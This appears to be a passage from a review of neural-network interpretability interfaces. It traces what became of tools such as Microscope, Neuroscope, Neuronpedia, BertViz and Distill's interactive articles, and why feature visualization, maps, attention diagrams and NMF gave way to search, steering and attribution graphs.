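I can't tell whether Microscope still works, because OpenAI's announcement does not give the site's current status. Youngjin Shin has built a public playground based on *Feature Visualization*, with pictures for more than 1,500 units of InceptionV1. Another community site shows each channel's optimized image beside its ten top-activating photographs and marks which part of each photograph mattered most. Each site covers a single network, whereas Microscope let researchers compare eight or nine.

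Neuroscope has fallen behind the models people study. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, describe it as the main inspiration for their own tool but report that nobody has kept it up to date. Whether the site still loads is not established. Adding new models would not be enough, however, because in many of them each neuron multiplies two numbers together. The activation is

Swish(*g*) × *u*, where Swish(*g*) = *g* / (1 + e^(−*g*)),

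and the model computes both *g* and *u* from the token's vector.

If *g* = 2 and *u* = 3, the activation is about 5.3. If *g* = −2 and *u* = −3, it is about 0.7, because Swish never falls below about −0.28. A page that lists the strongest activations would show the first case but not the second.

Gerstner and Schütze found that this matters for a neuron in the last layer of the open model OLMo-7B. The neuron's weights connect it to the word "again". When both numbers were positive, the strongest examples had no obvious pattern. When both were negative, which happened about 17% of the time, the strongest examples were mostly places where "again" was a likely next word, such as after "once". A Neuroscope-style page would not have shown this, the neuron's clearest function. GLUScope shows 16 examples for each measurement under all four combinations of signs. Its website has pages for only a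 few neurons, but users can make others from the stored data.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI's GPT-2 viewer still works. The paper by Bills and colleagues was still online in June 2026, but OpenAI stored the viewer's data separately, and that data may no longer be available. In an undated report, SourcePulse found that the code had not changed for a year.

Part of this work survives on Neuronpedia. The site started in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small, with data and code from OpenAI and more data from Neuroscope (Lin, 2025, *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*). Not every page is useful. On the page for neuron 2991 in the first layer, GPT-4 Turbo's explanation is that there is not enough information, because every activation it received was zero.

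### What the Distill articles cost

The Distill articles have lasted better than most of the software. The text of *Feature Visualization* was online in July 2026, and the text of *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* was online in August. The journal announced a one-year hiatus in July 2021, which its editors said they might extend indefinitely (Distill, 2021). Topos Institute's *Distilling Research at Scale* (2025) describes the journal as having closed, largely because of burnout, without a successor.

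Distill's editors were volunteers with other jobs. For some early articles, they spent more than 50 hours helping with diagrams, writing and presentation, which they compared to writing a short article themselves. They had founded the journal believing that interactive articles were rare because institutions did not treat them as real publications. After four years, they concluded that having a journal made little difference. They thought the main obstacles were the effort and the unusual combination of scientific and design skills that each article required.

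The 50 hours include help with prose as well as interactive diagrams, and exclude the authors' own time. The editors also blamed conflicts that came from running a journal. They mentored authors whose work they might have to reject, and critics objected when they published their own articles in it. Still, their account is good evidence that the format took too much work for volunteers to support at the standard the editors wanted. They recommended that authors publish such articles on their own websites, and left Distill's template free for anyone to use.

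Building an interface has since become much cheaper. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (*Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, 2026) say that an interpretability tool can often be built for a few dollars with one well-written prompt to an AI model. They released a public directory of these tools because they are hard to find. Upkeep still takes a lot of work. Neuronpedia's developers postponed most major changes for about two months in 2025 to prepare their code for others to use. High building costs may explain why few people copied the Distill interfaces before 2021, but they don't explain well why such designs are still rare.

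### Optimized images as labels

Optimizing images is a method that does not transfer easily to language models, because words cannot change in small steps. A program could use a blend of two words, such as "cat" and "dog", but the best blend may not match any real word.

In *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* (2024), Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar avoided blends by adapting a method for attacking language models. The program uses gradients to suggest token replacements that might raise a neuron's activation, runs the model on some of them, and keeps the ones that work best. Optimizing activation alone tends to produce strings of unrelated tokens, the textual counterpart of the noise in early optimized images. The researchers therefore rewarded fluency as well and maximized

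*f*(*t*) − λ*H*(*t*),

where *f*(*t*) is the activation on the prompt *t*, and *H*(*t*) measures how unlikely the model finds the prompt's tokens on average.

Suppose a garbled prompt has an activation of 5 and an *H* of 8, while a readable one has 4 for both. With λ = 0.1, the garbled prompt scores higher, 4.2 to 3.6, but with λ = 0.5 the readable one does, 2 to 1. The program optimizes prompts for many values of λ at once, so the user can compare garbled prompts that produce strong activations with readable ones that produce weaker activations. Thompson and colleagues produced prompts for neurons, output scores and arbitrary directions in activation space. These prompts can show how a unit responds to text that differs slightly from anything in a dataset.

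Optimized text is possible, but neither Monitor nor Neuronpedia uses it as the main label for a unit. One likely reason is that it saves the reader little work. Readers can take in a picture at a glance, but they have to read several optimized prompts and work out what they share, as they do with top-activating passages. The idea has reappeared in work by Tigges and colleagues, who tested labels by having a model write text from neurons' descriptions.

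Vision researchers still use feature visualization. *Investigation of cardinality classification for bacterial colony counting using explainable artificial intelligence* (2026) applies it to MicrobiaNet, a network that classifies images by the number of bacterial colonies in them. The researchers followed the 2017 method, starting from noise and optimizing eight images for each of the network's detectors. They also made heatmaps of the regions that influenced the classification.

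*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) uses Lucent to make pictures of sparse autoencoder features. It also samples photographs from ten ranges of activation, to avoid the illusion that top examples can create, and measures the features' responses to artificial curves. Researchers still use feature visualization after the Tübingen experiments and later criticism, but in careful work the picture is now one piece of evidence among several. Since they kept the method for images despite its weaknesses, its poor fit to text explains its absence from language-model interfaces better than those weaknesses do.

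### Maps as the way in

Anthropic revived the map in 2024 with *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They published interactive UMAP plots of the features around selected ones, measuring closeness by the cosine of the angle between two features' directions. They found features for Alcatraz, the Golden State Warriors and the 1906 earthquake near a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge.

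These maps avoid one fault of activation atlases, which average all the vectors that fall into a grid cell. Each point on these maps is a single feature with its own examples. Readers can also check whether neighbouring features are really close by measuring the angle between them in the original space. The maps also made it possible to compare autoencoders of different sizes. One San Francisco feature in the smallest autoencoder became two features in the middle one and eleven narrower ones in the largest.

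However, the researchers had chosen the features before they drew the maps around them. Neuronpedia's main entry points are search, steering and attribution graphs. At 1,000 legible labelled points per screen, a map of the site's more than 50 million features and other vectors would fill more than 50,000 screens. Someone looking for features about deception can find them much faster by searching for the word than by browsing such a map.

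Scale was therefore probably a bigger reason for replacing the map than distortion was, since researchers still publish maps despite knowing about the distortion. This is an inference from the interfaces, not a documented decision. Search also has a drawback, because it works only for people who know what to look for. Researchers found high-low frequency detectors, for example, by browsing. Neuronpedia's page for jumping to a random feature allows some browsing, but it doesn't show the features near it.

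### Attention lines as explanations

The reasons for abandoning attention as the main explanation are the best documented, because Vig, the developer of *BertViz*, gives them. Vig warns that attention may not explain a prediction, and adds in the tool's documentation that a long input can make a notebook hosted on Google's Colab service disconnect. The number of weights grows with the square of the input's length, so 1,000 tokens would produce a million weights for a single BERT head. Users can restrict the display to certain layers or heads, which reduces the number of plots but leaves each one just as crowded.

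The diagrams are still popular. BertViz has about 7,900 stars on GitHub and gained 159 of them in a recent 96-day period, though stars measure interest more than use. Lines between words and internal units also remain central to attribution graphs, where they represent estimated contributions to later units instead of attention weights. This suggests that the weak evidence for attention mattered more than any dislike of the lines.

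### Groups computed for each input

Few tools still use non-negative matrix factorization to display activations, but sparse autoencoders are similar. Both represent an activation vector as a sum of directions with non-negative coefficients, although an autoencoder's directions are the same for every input.

The newer neurons are also a poor fit for NMF, because their activations can be negative. In the OLMo neuron described above, *g* was positive and *u* negative about 68% of the time, so its activation was negative on at least that share of tokens. Setting these values to zero would discard most of what the neuron did. A program could instead give each neuron separate columns for positive and negative activations, turning (5, −2) into (5, 0, 0, 2), but this would double the size of the table.

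NMF's one remaining advantage is that it needs no training beyond the input being studied, so a user could apply it to a new model on the day of its release. NMF may have disappeared partly because Ecco, the tool that offered it for language models, was not maintained. But the need for stable units is the stronger reason, and the Distill team had already recognized that need in 2018.

### A grammar of interfaces

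The Distill team's grammar never became a common way to design tools. The closest equivalent is LIT's spec, but the spec connects models to existing panels, while the grammar was meant to suggest combinations nobody had tried. There is no evidence that the spec was based on the grammar.

The reasons for the grammar's neglect are mostly undocumented. It seems to fit text, since tokens can replace positions in a photograph and attention heads can be another kind of unit. It made few claims that an experiment could test, and later experiments did not discredit it. But no user tests supported it either, so other developers had little reason to adopt its terms.

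The grammar also described interfaces but didn't produce them. A researcher who used it still had to write the code for the computation and the display, which required the scarce mix of skills that Distill's editors identified. Current tools spread through working code instead. Lin reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, built a new steering application from Neuronpedia's components after a single prompt, with no human corrections.
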